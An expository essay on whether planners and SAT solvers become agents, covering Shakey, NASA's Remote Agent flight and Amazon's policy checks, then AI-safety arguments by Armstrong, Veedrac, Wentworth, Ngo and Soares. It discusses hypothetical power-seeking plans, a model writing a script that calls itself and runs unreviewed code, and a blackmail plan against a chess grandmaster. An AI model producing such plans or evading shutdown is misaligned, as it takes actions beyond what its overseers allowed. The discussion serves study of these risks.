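SRI worked on the robot, nicknamed Shakey, from 1966 to 1972. *Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reports that it could do tasks that required planning, finding routes and rearranging simple objects. Work on Shakey also led to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, whose development Fikes and Nilsson (1993) describe. STRIPS made plans, and a separate program, PLANEX, carried them out.

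The Williams College lecture notes *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics* explain how STRIPS and PLANEX worked together. PLANEX accepted a goal from the user, called STRIPS for a plan and ran the plan by calling routines such as "navigate to". It also tracked the state of the world and compared it with the preconditions of the steps ahead. The routines did some searching too. For example, "navigate to" planned a path within a room and made small corrections on the way.

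PLANEX could also take advantage of good luck. If the robot couldn't push a box to the window because another box was already there, PLANEX used the other box and continued with the plan. The system could also reuse part of an old plan, such as the steps for closing a window, in a new task, which reduced planning time. It kept useful sequences of actions from one task to the next, but the user supplied the goal each time.

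Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) write in *Shakey* that the robot could perceive its world, plan how to achieve a goal and act to carry out the plan. That describes the robot with all its programs, and STRIPS, one of those programs, did only the planning.

### Remote Agent

In May 1999 NASA let a set of programs named Remote Agent control part of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft testing new technology such as an ion engine. Remote Agent ran the ion engine, the camera and some power switches, and instructed the programs that navigated and turned the spacecraft.

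*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes Remote Agent's three main programs. A planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks. The Executive broke each task into commands and sent them. The third program, Livingstone, worked out the equipment's state from the commands and sensor readings, and suggested repairs.

The stored list of goals had only two entries: spend an hour a day determining the spacecraft's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Ground staff could edit the list by radio. The navigation program supplied details, such as which asteroids to photograph and how to direct the thrust. The planner worked out the rest from rules that engineers had written. For example, the camera has to point at an asteroid to photograph it, so the planner scheduled a turn.

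A plan took 50 to 90 minutes to generate, so the Executive couldn't request a new one whenever something went wrong. Remote Agent had two ways to deal with faults. If the camera didn't switch on, for example, Livingstone looked for the most likely cause and suggested a repair, such as sending the command again. The plan allowed extra time for such delays, so it stayed in force. If no repair worked, the Executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby mode and requested a new plan that met the goals as well as possible without the camera.

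### A formula with a horizon of one

Livingstone is the closest of these programs to a SAT solver. Williams and Nayak (1996) explain in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* that Livingstone describes each component by a list of modes, such as "on", "off", "resettable" and "failed" for the device that operates a valve. It uses propositional formulas to describe how the component behaves in each mode and how it moves between modes. For example, if the device is on and receives the command "open", it passes "open" to the valve.

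Livingstone diagnoses a fault by searching for the most likely combination of modes that agrees with the sensor readings. It repairs the fault by searching for the lowest-penalty commands that achieve the current goal by the next moment. It uses the same model and search procedure for both. When a combination fails, Livingstone records the part responsible and skips other combinations that contain it, much as a SAT solver learns a clause. But its search covers only the present and the next moment, so its formulas resemble a parcel formula with a horizon of 1.

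Williams and Nayak give the example of a spacecraft with two main engines. Some of its valves can change position only once, because a small explosive charge moves them. If the left engine overheats, the spacecraft can get thrust from the right one by firing two of these valves and opening several ordinary ones. Firing more of them would also work, but would use up valves that the spacecraft might need later. Livingstone avoids this because its users assign each command a penalty. If they gave the explosive valves low penalties and the ordinary valves high ones, the same program would fire more of the explosive valves.

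Livingstone was tested on a simulated spacecraft, using a model with 80 components and 11,101 clauses. It dealt with seven kinds of failure, and neither diagnosis nor repair took much more than six seconds on a workstation of the time. It never had to check more than 20 candidates, although 80 components with three or four modes each have far too many combinations to check one by one. There were too few sensors to narrow the explanations to one, so Livingstone kept two or three likely ones in each case.

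Engineers also began to use Livingstone to control a bioreactor, a scientific instrument. This resembles an experiment that keeps the solver and replaces everything around it. The program that kept a spacecraft's engine supplied with fuel could serve different goals in a laboratory, because both the model and the goals came from outside the program.

### Five days in May

Remote Agent took control at 11:04 on Monday 17 May, California time. The planner soon had to undo more of its choices than in a rehearsal the day before, but it still found a correct plan. The file of target asteroids on the spacecraft differed from the one on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem from the one the team had tested.

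The team couldn't rely on anything breaking during the test, so it fed Remote Agent false sensor readings. The first set made the camera's power switch seem to have failed, and Remote Agent made a new plan. This is good evidence that the whole system adapted, as an agent should when it loses an option. But the switch hadn't actually failed, so Remote Agent was adapting to its sensor readings, whether or not they were accurate.

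At about 7:00 on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine when it should have. The Executive was stuck, although the spacecraft and the rest of Remote Agent were working normally. The team sent simple commands to find out more and then ended the run. By then Remote Agent had met about 70% of the test's objectives.

The cause was a deadlock, in which two parts of the Executive running at the same time each waited for a signal that only the other could send. According to Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, more than 300 hours of testing the whole system had not revealed the error, because it occurred only with very precise and unlikely timing.

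The team wrote a correction but did not install it because there was too little time to test it. Instead, the team designed a new six-hour run, tested it overnight and started it on Friday. This time a sensor reading never reached Remote Agent, so its estimate of the ion engine's state was wrong. The error did no harm, and Remote Agent met the remaining objectives.

A better planner would not have prevented either problem, because both involved parts of the loop that did no planning. The deadlock was in the program that carried out the plans, and the lost reading affected the program's information about the world. On Tuesday the people on the ground were also part of the loop, since they noticed the failure and decided what to do instead.

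The planner had already caused trouble during development. Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports for the whole project, 233 of them about the planner. About 45% of those 233 concerned the planner's model of the spacecraft, and fewer than 10% concerned its general search program. In many of the late reports, the planner worked correctly but couldn't find a plan in time. For instance, testers had assumed that the spacecraft never needed more than 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour.

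The team therefore adjusted the two-day schedule to avoid the worst cases. Remote Agent might need a new plan at any second of those two days, and the team estimated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of the 172,800 seconds, or 14 minutes in total. The team also prepared a procedure for those failures. An NP oracle would have made this work on the search unnecessary, but someone would still have had to find out how long the turns took.

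Bernard and colleagues did not consider Remote Agent's behaviour new in kind for a spacecraft. Conventional programs that keep a spacecraft pointed the right way also respond to the current situation without waiting for orders, and engineers can predict what they will do within certain limits. But Remote Agent could also put together a sequence of actions that nobody had written in advance, so it passes the closed-door test. It could not learn new rules. Livingstone's models included an "unknown" failure, which let Remote Agent conclude that a component had failed in some unforeseen way, but it could not work out how the component now behaved and therefore fails the swapped-wires test.

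### Looking for the fault with another search program

In 1997, two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues checked part of the Executive with SPIN. This program goes through all the orders in which the parts of a system can run and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. It found five errors, one of which had the same form as the later deadlock.

The error was in a monitoring program that slept until something changed. Before going back to sleep, it checked for new changes. If a change came after this check but before the program fell asleep, the wake-up signal had no effect and the program went to sleep without responding to the change. Havelund and colleagues recommended preventing any interruption between the check and the sleep. The code that failed in flight was in a different part of the Executive, which the 1997 analysis had not covered.

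Describing the code to SPIN took about 12 person-weeks. The checks took about one week, and a single run needed at most 20 seconds. Here too, the encoding took far more human effort than the search.

SPIN produced a list of steps leading to a fault, and the engineers used it to correct the program. Chip designers use the answers of SAT solvers in the same way.

### A billion questions a day

Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers and storage, uses solvers far more heavily than NASA did. Its customers write policies that determine who may use which files and machines. *Zelkova*, a talk about the system that checks these policies, gives "is resource C accessible by unauthenticated principals" as a typical question. An unauthenticated principal is anyone or anything that makes a request without proving its identity. The system translates the policy and the question into a query for several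 SMT solvers, which are extended SAT solvers.

Suppose a company lets anyone read files labeled "press" and wants to know whether someone without a login can read its payroll file. The formula states that such a person requests the payroll file and that the policy allows the request. If somebody labeled the payroll file "press" by mistake, a satisfying assignment describes a request that would get through. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the policy blocks every such request.

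The company would treat the satisfying assignment as a warning. A thief could use the same assignment as instructions for a break-in.

The talk reports that Zelkova had grown to process over a billion queries a day, which is more than 11,000 a second. Whalen's 2023 talk, *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*, gives the same daily figure, but for Amazon's use of SAT and SMT solvers more broadly, including checks of network protections, program code and hardware.

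Remote Agent's planner made only a few plans during its flight, but it has a much better claim to be part of an agent than the solver that answers Amazon's policy questions. That solver's answers are facts about policies, and neither the solver nor the formula specifies an action to take next. The number of queries a solver answers is therefore weak evidence of agency.

A customer could add a program that rejects any new policy the solver finds would let strangers in. The solver's answer would then have an immediate effect, but the program would be following a fixed rule, like a thermostat. A program using the same solver could instead keep rewriting a policy until the policy kept strangers out and still let employees in, which would be closer to an encoding loop.

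### How the cases compare

| System | Who writes the description? | When does the search run? | Who acts on the answer? | What happens when the world changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA3 with the loop Green described | the user writes the axioms and the goal | for each question, and again if a push misses | the robot | the robot looks again and the new position goes into the next problem |
| Shakey with STRIPS | researchers describe the actions; the user gives the goal | when PLANEX asks for a plan | PLANEX | PLANEX compares the situation with what the plan needs |
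| Remote Agent's planner | engineers write the model; ground staff and the navigation program supply goals | for each new period, and after faults that Livingstone can't repair | the Executive | the Executive requests a new plan |
| Livingstone | engineers write the model; the Executive passes on goals | as commands and sensor readings come in | the Executive | Livingstone looks for the cause and a repair |
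| Amazon's policy checks | a program translates the customer's policy and question | over a billion times a day | the customer, if anyone | a new policy needs a new query |

In every row, the goal or question comes from outside the search program. This counts against the idea that useful planning requires the planner to have its own goals. But engineers chose to build the systems this way, so the cases show that people can keep goals separate from the search, not that every successful design will do so. There are also very few cases, and Remote Agent's test ended within a week.

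The search programs were also weak. Green's robot problems involved a few boxes and a ramp, and NASA's planner needed about an hour to schedule a few activities. If a planner begins to behave like an agent only when it can solve much harder problems, none of these programs could have shown that behavior.

The descriptions were also narrow. Remote Agent's models covered the engine, the camera and a few other systems on board. Ground staff could switch off the whole experiment with a single command sent to a separate program. The planner had no action for blocking that command and no way to represent the people who might send it. Its good behaviour towards them is therefore weak evidence of how a planner would behave if its description included them.

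## Can a solver's answer itself create an agent?

In all of these systems, people built the loop first and then put a planner into it. But a solver's plan could itself include the step "start a program that keeps calling this solver and acts on the answers". Anyone who carries out that plan creates the loop, although the solver had no goals of its own. People who place agency in the loop have to explain this case, because here the loop comes from the solver's answer.

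### Using the planner as a resource

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan a planning system can offer is to turn the system into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better as the system gets smarter. When someone asks the system for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they control, such as energy, money and influence, the best plan is the one that uses those resources most effectively. The system is itself one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful.

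A solver's plan could create an agent without openly saying so. A long list of steps might turn the solver into an agent as a side effect, or copy its software into another program that acts. The plan might also lead people to consult the solver often and always follow its advice, so that they serve as the sensors and motors of the encoding loop.

The argument requires only a ranking of plans, although Armstrong writes about what tools "want". Suppose the robot has to move 100 parcels, and its gripper slips on one pick-up in ten. To deliver all of them with 99.9% probability, a fixed list of commands needs five attempts at each pick-up, or 500 in total. A program that checks the gripper after every attempt and moves on once it holds the parcel needs about 111 attempts on average. If the user wants to save attempts, "start this program" ranks above the fixed list. That program is a simple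 loop that contains no solver. Armstrong expects a loop containing the whole planning system to do better still, since it could also deal with closed doors and other surprises.

One commenter objected that a tool does nothing by default, and that if someone tells it to do a limited task and stop, creating an agent that carries on would disobey the instruction. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still turn the tool into an agent. A SAT solver, for example, always stops after returning an assignment, but this doesn't limit what the assignment describes. To limit that, the encoder would have to add a clause such as "no program is running at the last step", which requires a variable for running programs.

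The commenter also pointed out that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. This is a fair point about a program whose plans contain only roads and turnings. Another commenter thought the trouble starts when a system can reason about changes to itself, and imagined a machine with two modules, each for a different type of problem. When asked to solve a problem of one type as cheaply as possible, the machine sells the other module on eBay, even though its owner may need that module tomorrow. A solver could return this plan only if the formula listed selling a module as an action.

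Armstrong said he could construct a simple example in which a tool's top plan is to make itself into an agent. He considered it an open question how far such examples apply to the real world.

### A script for getting paperclips

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), the blogger Veedrac imagines a language model with excellent intuition but no wants, no memory between calls and only about ten seconds of connected thought at a time. A user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model returns a short script to run on the user's computer.

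The script prompts the model for a list of ideas. For each one, it calls the model again for code that implements the idea, then runs that code without showing it to anyone. Veedrac argues that the model doesn't need a hidden motive to write such a script. The model has rough information about what scripts and language models can do, and combining them is a good answer to the question. It even has to make up the command for calling itself, because it has no information about how the user runs it.

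In the story, the user reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the user had run it. The script might fail, and the printed version contains a misspelt variable name that stops the ideas from reaching the second call. It might order far too many paperclips. Or the output of one call might include the observation that nothing coordinates the others, along with code to measure the remaining time. Later calls might rewrite the whole program, spread it across a network of computers and store the results in a database. The model would stay the same while the programs around it changed.

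The original script isn't a complete encoding loop, because it never checks the results. It tries the second idea whether or not the first one works, so it fails the closed-door test. The later versions could pass, since they record what happens and respond to it. Veedrac counts even the original script as an agent, because it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it. By either standard, the model's answer supplied most of what was missing.

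Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from how good the answers are, and that agents are just an effective tool that tends to appear in very good answers. The agent can be a few badly written scripts, as long as they "pump the optimality machine". Forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't help much, because its answer could be to call another model instead.

### When can a formula have such an answer?

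The imaginary model can write this script because its training text covered scripts and language models. A SAT solver has no information apart from its formula, so its answer can create an agent only under three conditions:

- The formula lets plans run programs or call a solver, or its variables spell out a program.
- The test for success favours answers that build a loop.
- Someone carries out the answer.

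The parcel formula doesn't allow plans of this kind. None of its five solutions at horizon 4 involves building anything, and a longer horizon only allows more trips between the rooms. A more powerful solver wouldn't change this, because even an NP oracle would have to choose from the same five plans.

Suppose the encoder adds a seventh action, "switch on automatic mode", which starts an encoding loop that someone has already installed. In the formula, this action moves the parcel from A to B. A program that tests the horizons in order then finds a plan at horizon 1, switching on automatic mode, and never reaches the three-step plan. This is a small version of Armstrong's argument, with the shortest plan in place of the best one. But the encoder wrote the loop's usefulness into the action's effects, so the solver didn't discover it.

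To let the solver discover what the planner can do, the encoder could write a new formula describing the planner's own run, as Cook did for a Turing machine. This formula would have to contain the planner's input and clauses for every step. With an encoding like Cook's, it would always be larger than the formula being solved in that run, so a solver can't work through its own current run in full detail. In practice, the encoder would have to summarise the planner's abilities, and plans that rely on the summary would fail wherever it was wrong.

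Searching for programs, as Christiano proposed to do with a fast SAT algorithm, avoids the need for a special action. If a formula encodes a search for any program of at most n bits with a stated property, its variables represent the program's code. Whether the answer is an agent then depends mainly on the property. If the program only has to sort 1,000 lists, nothing in the test rewards it for observing the world or acting on it.

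A sorting program could still contain an agent in its unused code. Suppose the shortest sorting program takes 2,000 bits and n is 10,000, which leaves 8,000 bits that can hold anything. Fewer than one in 2⁴⁹⁸⁸ of the ways to fill them contain a particular 5,000-bit agent. The chance of getting any agent is higher because there are many possible ones, but the sorting test doesn't favor programs that contain one. Asking for the smallest program that sorts the lists removes the spare bits.

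Suppose instead that the formula tests a program by its consequences. It describes 50 simulated offices with different shops and prices, and the program has to obtain 10,000 paperclips in each. A fixed list of orders would fail in some offices, but a program that checks the prices and adapts could succeed in all of them. The solver can return such a program without having a goal involving paperclips, because the test selects for it.

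| Formula | Can an answer contain a loop? | Does the test favour one? | What happens if someone carries out the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel, horizon 4 | no | no | the robot moves a parcel |
| Parcel with "automatic mode" | yes, because the encoder listed it | yes, if the user wants the shortest plan | an existing loop starts |
| Program that sorts 1,000 lists | yes | no | the computer sorts lists |
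| Program that obtains paperclips in 50 offices | yes | yes | a new agent starts |

### Do most plans for hard tasks involve gaining power?

Some people think that for hard tasks, nearly every test of success favours plans that gain power. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is a fictionalised conversation between the forum writer Raemon and the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Raemon wrote it to explain a point from a long debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, researchers who disagreed about how closely intelligence and agency go together.

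Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He argues that most of the promising plans involve acquiring resources and include something that chooses actions for their consequences, since both help with almost any hard task. Most ways of acquiring resources would conflict with what people value. Few plans respect human values by accident, because a full description of those values would be very long, while a rule for choosing whatever works can be short.

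This argument is about the plans themselves, so it applies whether an agent, a solver or a person writes the list. Raemon imagines an optimistic researcher offering to read the plans and reject the harmful ones. The researcher might not recognise the harmful plans, or might have to read an enormous number before finding a good one.

In the comments, an optimist and a sceptic disagreed about the second difficulty. The optimist argued that if people can tell good plans from bad ones, they can find good plans by searching, even if they are rare. The sceptic replied that if one plan in 100 million is good and each takes ten hours to judge, finding one would take about 100,000 years. The sceptic added that the gap between recognising a solution and finding one is a substantial part of the P versus NP problem. The optimist proposed training a model to imitate people's judgements, which they thought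 works for most problems in machine learning.

An NP oracle would remove the sceptic's difficulty if someone could write the test as a formula, but it would also find plans that the test wrongly accepts. Another commenter considered a test that wrongly accepts one harmful plan in a million. Among the plans that pass, good ones outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to 1 if there are 100 harmful plans for every good one, but harmful ones outnumber good ones by 10⁴⁴ to 1 if there are 10⁵⁰ harmful plans for every good one. Further checks help, but they may wrongly accept the same ones.

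How common harmful plans are also depends on what form a plan can take. One commenter wrote that if the answer has to be a chemical mixture to inject into a patient, it could in principle contain tiny robots that seize power and then research a cure. But for that to work, an enormous number of parts would have to fit together, and most bad answers would kill both the cancer and the patient. If the answer is a program to run on a server, it already needs some power in the world to reach patients, so seeking more is a smaller step.

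Another commenter proposed searching all arrangements of 100 atoms for the smallest working OR gate. An arrangement that small can't contain a computer running an AI. The search also wouldn't favour a molecule that makes people care less about the risks of AI, because it tests each arrangement in a simulated vacuum with no people in it. In both examples, the encoder limits what an answer can do by choosing what it is made of and where it is tested.

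### Why a plan might need something that thinks

Nate Soares, who moderated the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, argued that such limits may rule out the useful plans too. A research plan that states in advance what to do after every possible result quickly becomes too large, as does a complete plan for a robot with partial information. The plan "do the experiment, think about the result and choose the next one" is much shorter, but carrying it out requires something that can do the thinking.

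For such a task, Soares expects an oracle to report that it found no plan, run out of time or memory, return a plan that runs a reasoning system, or ask for new observations and recommend only the next action. SAT solvers also report failure or run out of time. An oracle that keeps receiving observations is already part of an encoding loop. If the plan runs a reasoning system, people have to make sure that this system has suitable goals, even if the oracle has none.

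Soares used chess as an example because nobody can write down all the necessary moves before the game. Other commenters wondered whether a perfect book could let a beginner beat the champion Magnus Carlsen by forcing his replies. One examined an opening where Black's replies are fairly predictable, and calculated only a 20% chance that Black would make all six expected moves. Even if each reply were 98% certain, a 40-move line would go as planned only 45% of the time. The commenter who had proposed forcing Carlsen's replies dropped the idea.

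Soares accepted that a cure for cancer might not need a reasoning system if very fast trial and error were enough. Another commenter suggested changing Wentworth's claim from "most plans" to "most simple plans". For every plan to build an agent to solve the problem, there is another plan that directly lists what the agent would have done, though the list may be very long. The 100 parcels are a mild case, because the fixed list needed fewer than five times as many attempts as the loop. On this view, the hard problems may be those where the list is far longer than the agent's program.

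### From chess to the galaxy

Richard Ngo replied by applying Wentworth's argument to other tasks: winning a chess game against a grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United States, solving the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and taking over the galaxy.

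Ngo thought the argument clearly failed for chess, very likely failed for the poem and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to suppose it worked for the galaxy. Since the argument has the same structure each time, he asked what makes curing cancer different from chess. People may need a lot of agency to cure cancer, but they are bad at many kinds of abstract thinking, so a much less agent-like system might be better than them at curing cancer.

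One commenter replied that safety depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while founding a company is hard and closely connected to other people. Ngo accepted this but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times it. Another commenter thought a program might earn a billion dollars just by trading shares. But if the company had to sell a real product against strong competitors, the program would have to outwit them, and it would then be close to being able to outwit people in general.

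Others argued that even a chess program is safe only because its programmers limit it to the board. A person who had to win at chess might buy a chess program instead of learning to play. Another commenter suggested that a planner with wider knowledge might recommend asking the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid and then asking the planner for another plan. The grandmaster would realise that his opponent knew about his affair and would deliberately lose. This plan goes beyond the board and creates a loop, since the user has to come back for more instructions.

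Ngo agreed that highly agent-like systems would do such things and might win more reliably, but he was asking about the first AI able to do each task. If a less agent-like system can also do the task very well, selecting for success won't necessarily produce an agent. He hoped that the first systems capable of groundbreaking science would be much worse at taking over the world, just as humans dominated the planet before they could solve the Riemann hypothesis.

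A Claude model has since helped to prove that hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, presented the proof on 20 November 2026, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude worked on it for about six weeks. Alpöge chose directions for the search, though he acknowledged that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages.

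The proof supports Ngo's guess about this task and the reply about isolation, since solving an extremely hard problem didn't require a plan for gaining power. It is weaker evidence that hard problems don't need agents, because the proof came from weeks of back-and-forth between Alpöge and Claude, not from a single answer.

Another view is that the important difference between tasks is their length. *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* claims that AI's weakness at long tasks and its lack of behaviour that looks like wanting are more or less the same fact. By this account, a chess program that wins however its opponent plays already has a kind of goal, because it reliably steers the board towards checkmate. *Chess bots do not have goals* objects that such a program doesn't look for more games, set traps for weaker players or react when an opponent makes an illegal move.

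The two essays describe different parts of the same behaviour. A chess program adapts to changes on the board and ignores everything else, much as MapleSAT adapts only to its clauses. Longer games would require it to plan further ahead, but wouldn't by themselves give it a way to act outside the board. For a task such as founding a company, the planner's description has to include the outside world from the start.

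### Do solvers therefore tend to become agents?

Armstrong and Veedrac describe how solvers could lead to agents without anyone intending it. A user asks for a better answer to a broad question, the answer contains a program that keeps sending queries, and someone runs it. The solver itself doesn't change during this process. The same program that moves a parcel when given the parcel formula produces an agent when given the formula about 50 offices. The tendency to produce agents therefore comes from the questions, the tests and what people do with the answers. A better solver can strengthen this tendency, because a weaker one might run out of time on the 50 offices and return nothing.

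People have reasons to ask broader questions. The commenter who compared injections with programs expected economic pressure to build real agents, because systems that can interact with the world in more ways are worth more. In the discussion of Armstrong's argument, one reader asked how to keep people from making a tool more like an agent when every small step seems sensible. Another thought that automation naturally progresses from question-answering systems to tools to agents. These comments are about what people would do, and they would apply even if no solver had any preference about what happened to its answers.

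Veedrac's user avoided the danger by reading the script and not running it. Veedrac acknowledges that someone could take this as evidence that systems without goals are much safer, since an intelligent agent would have tried to get the user to run the script. A solver has no such aim. But the user could read the script because it was only a few lines long. Nobody can read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, and mathematicians accept it because Lean can check every step. If an answer of that length were a program for acting in the world, the user would need an equally reliable test of what it would do.
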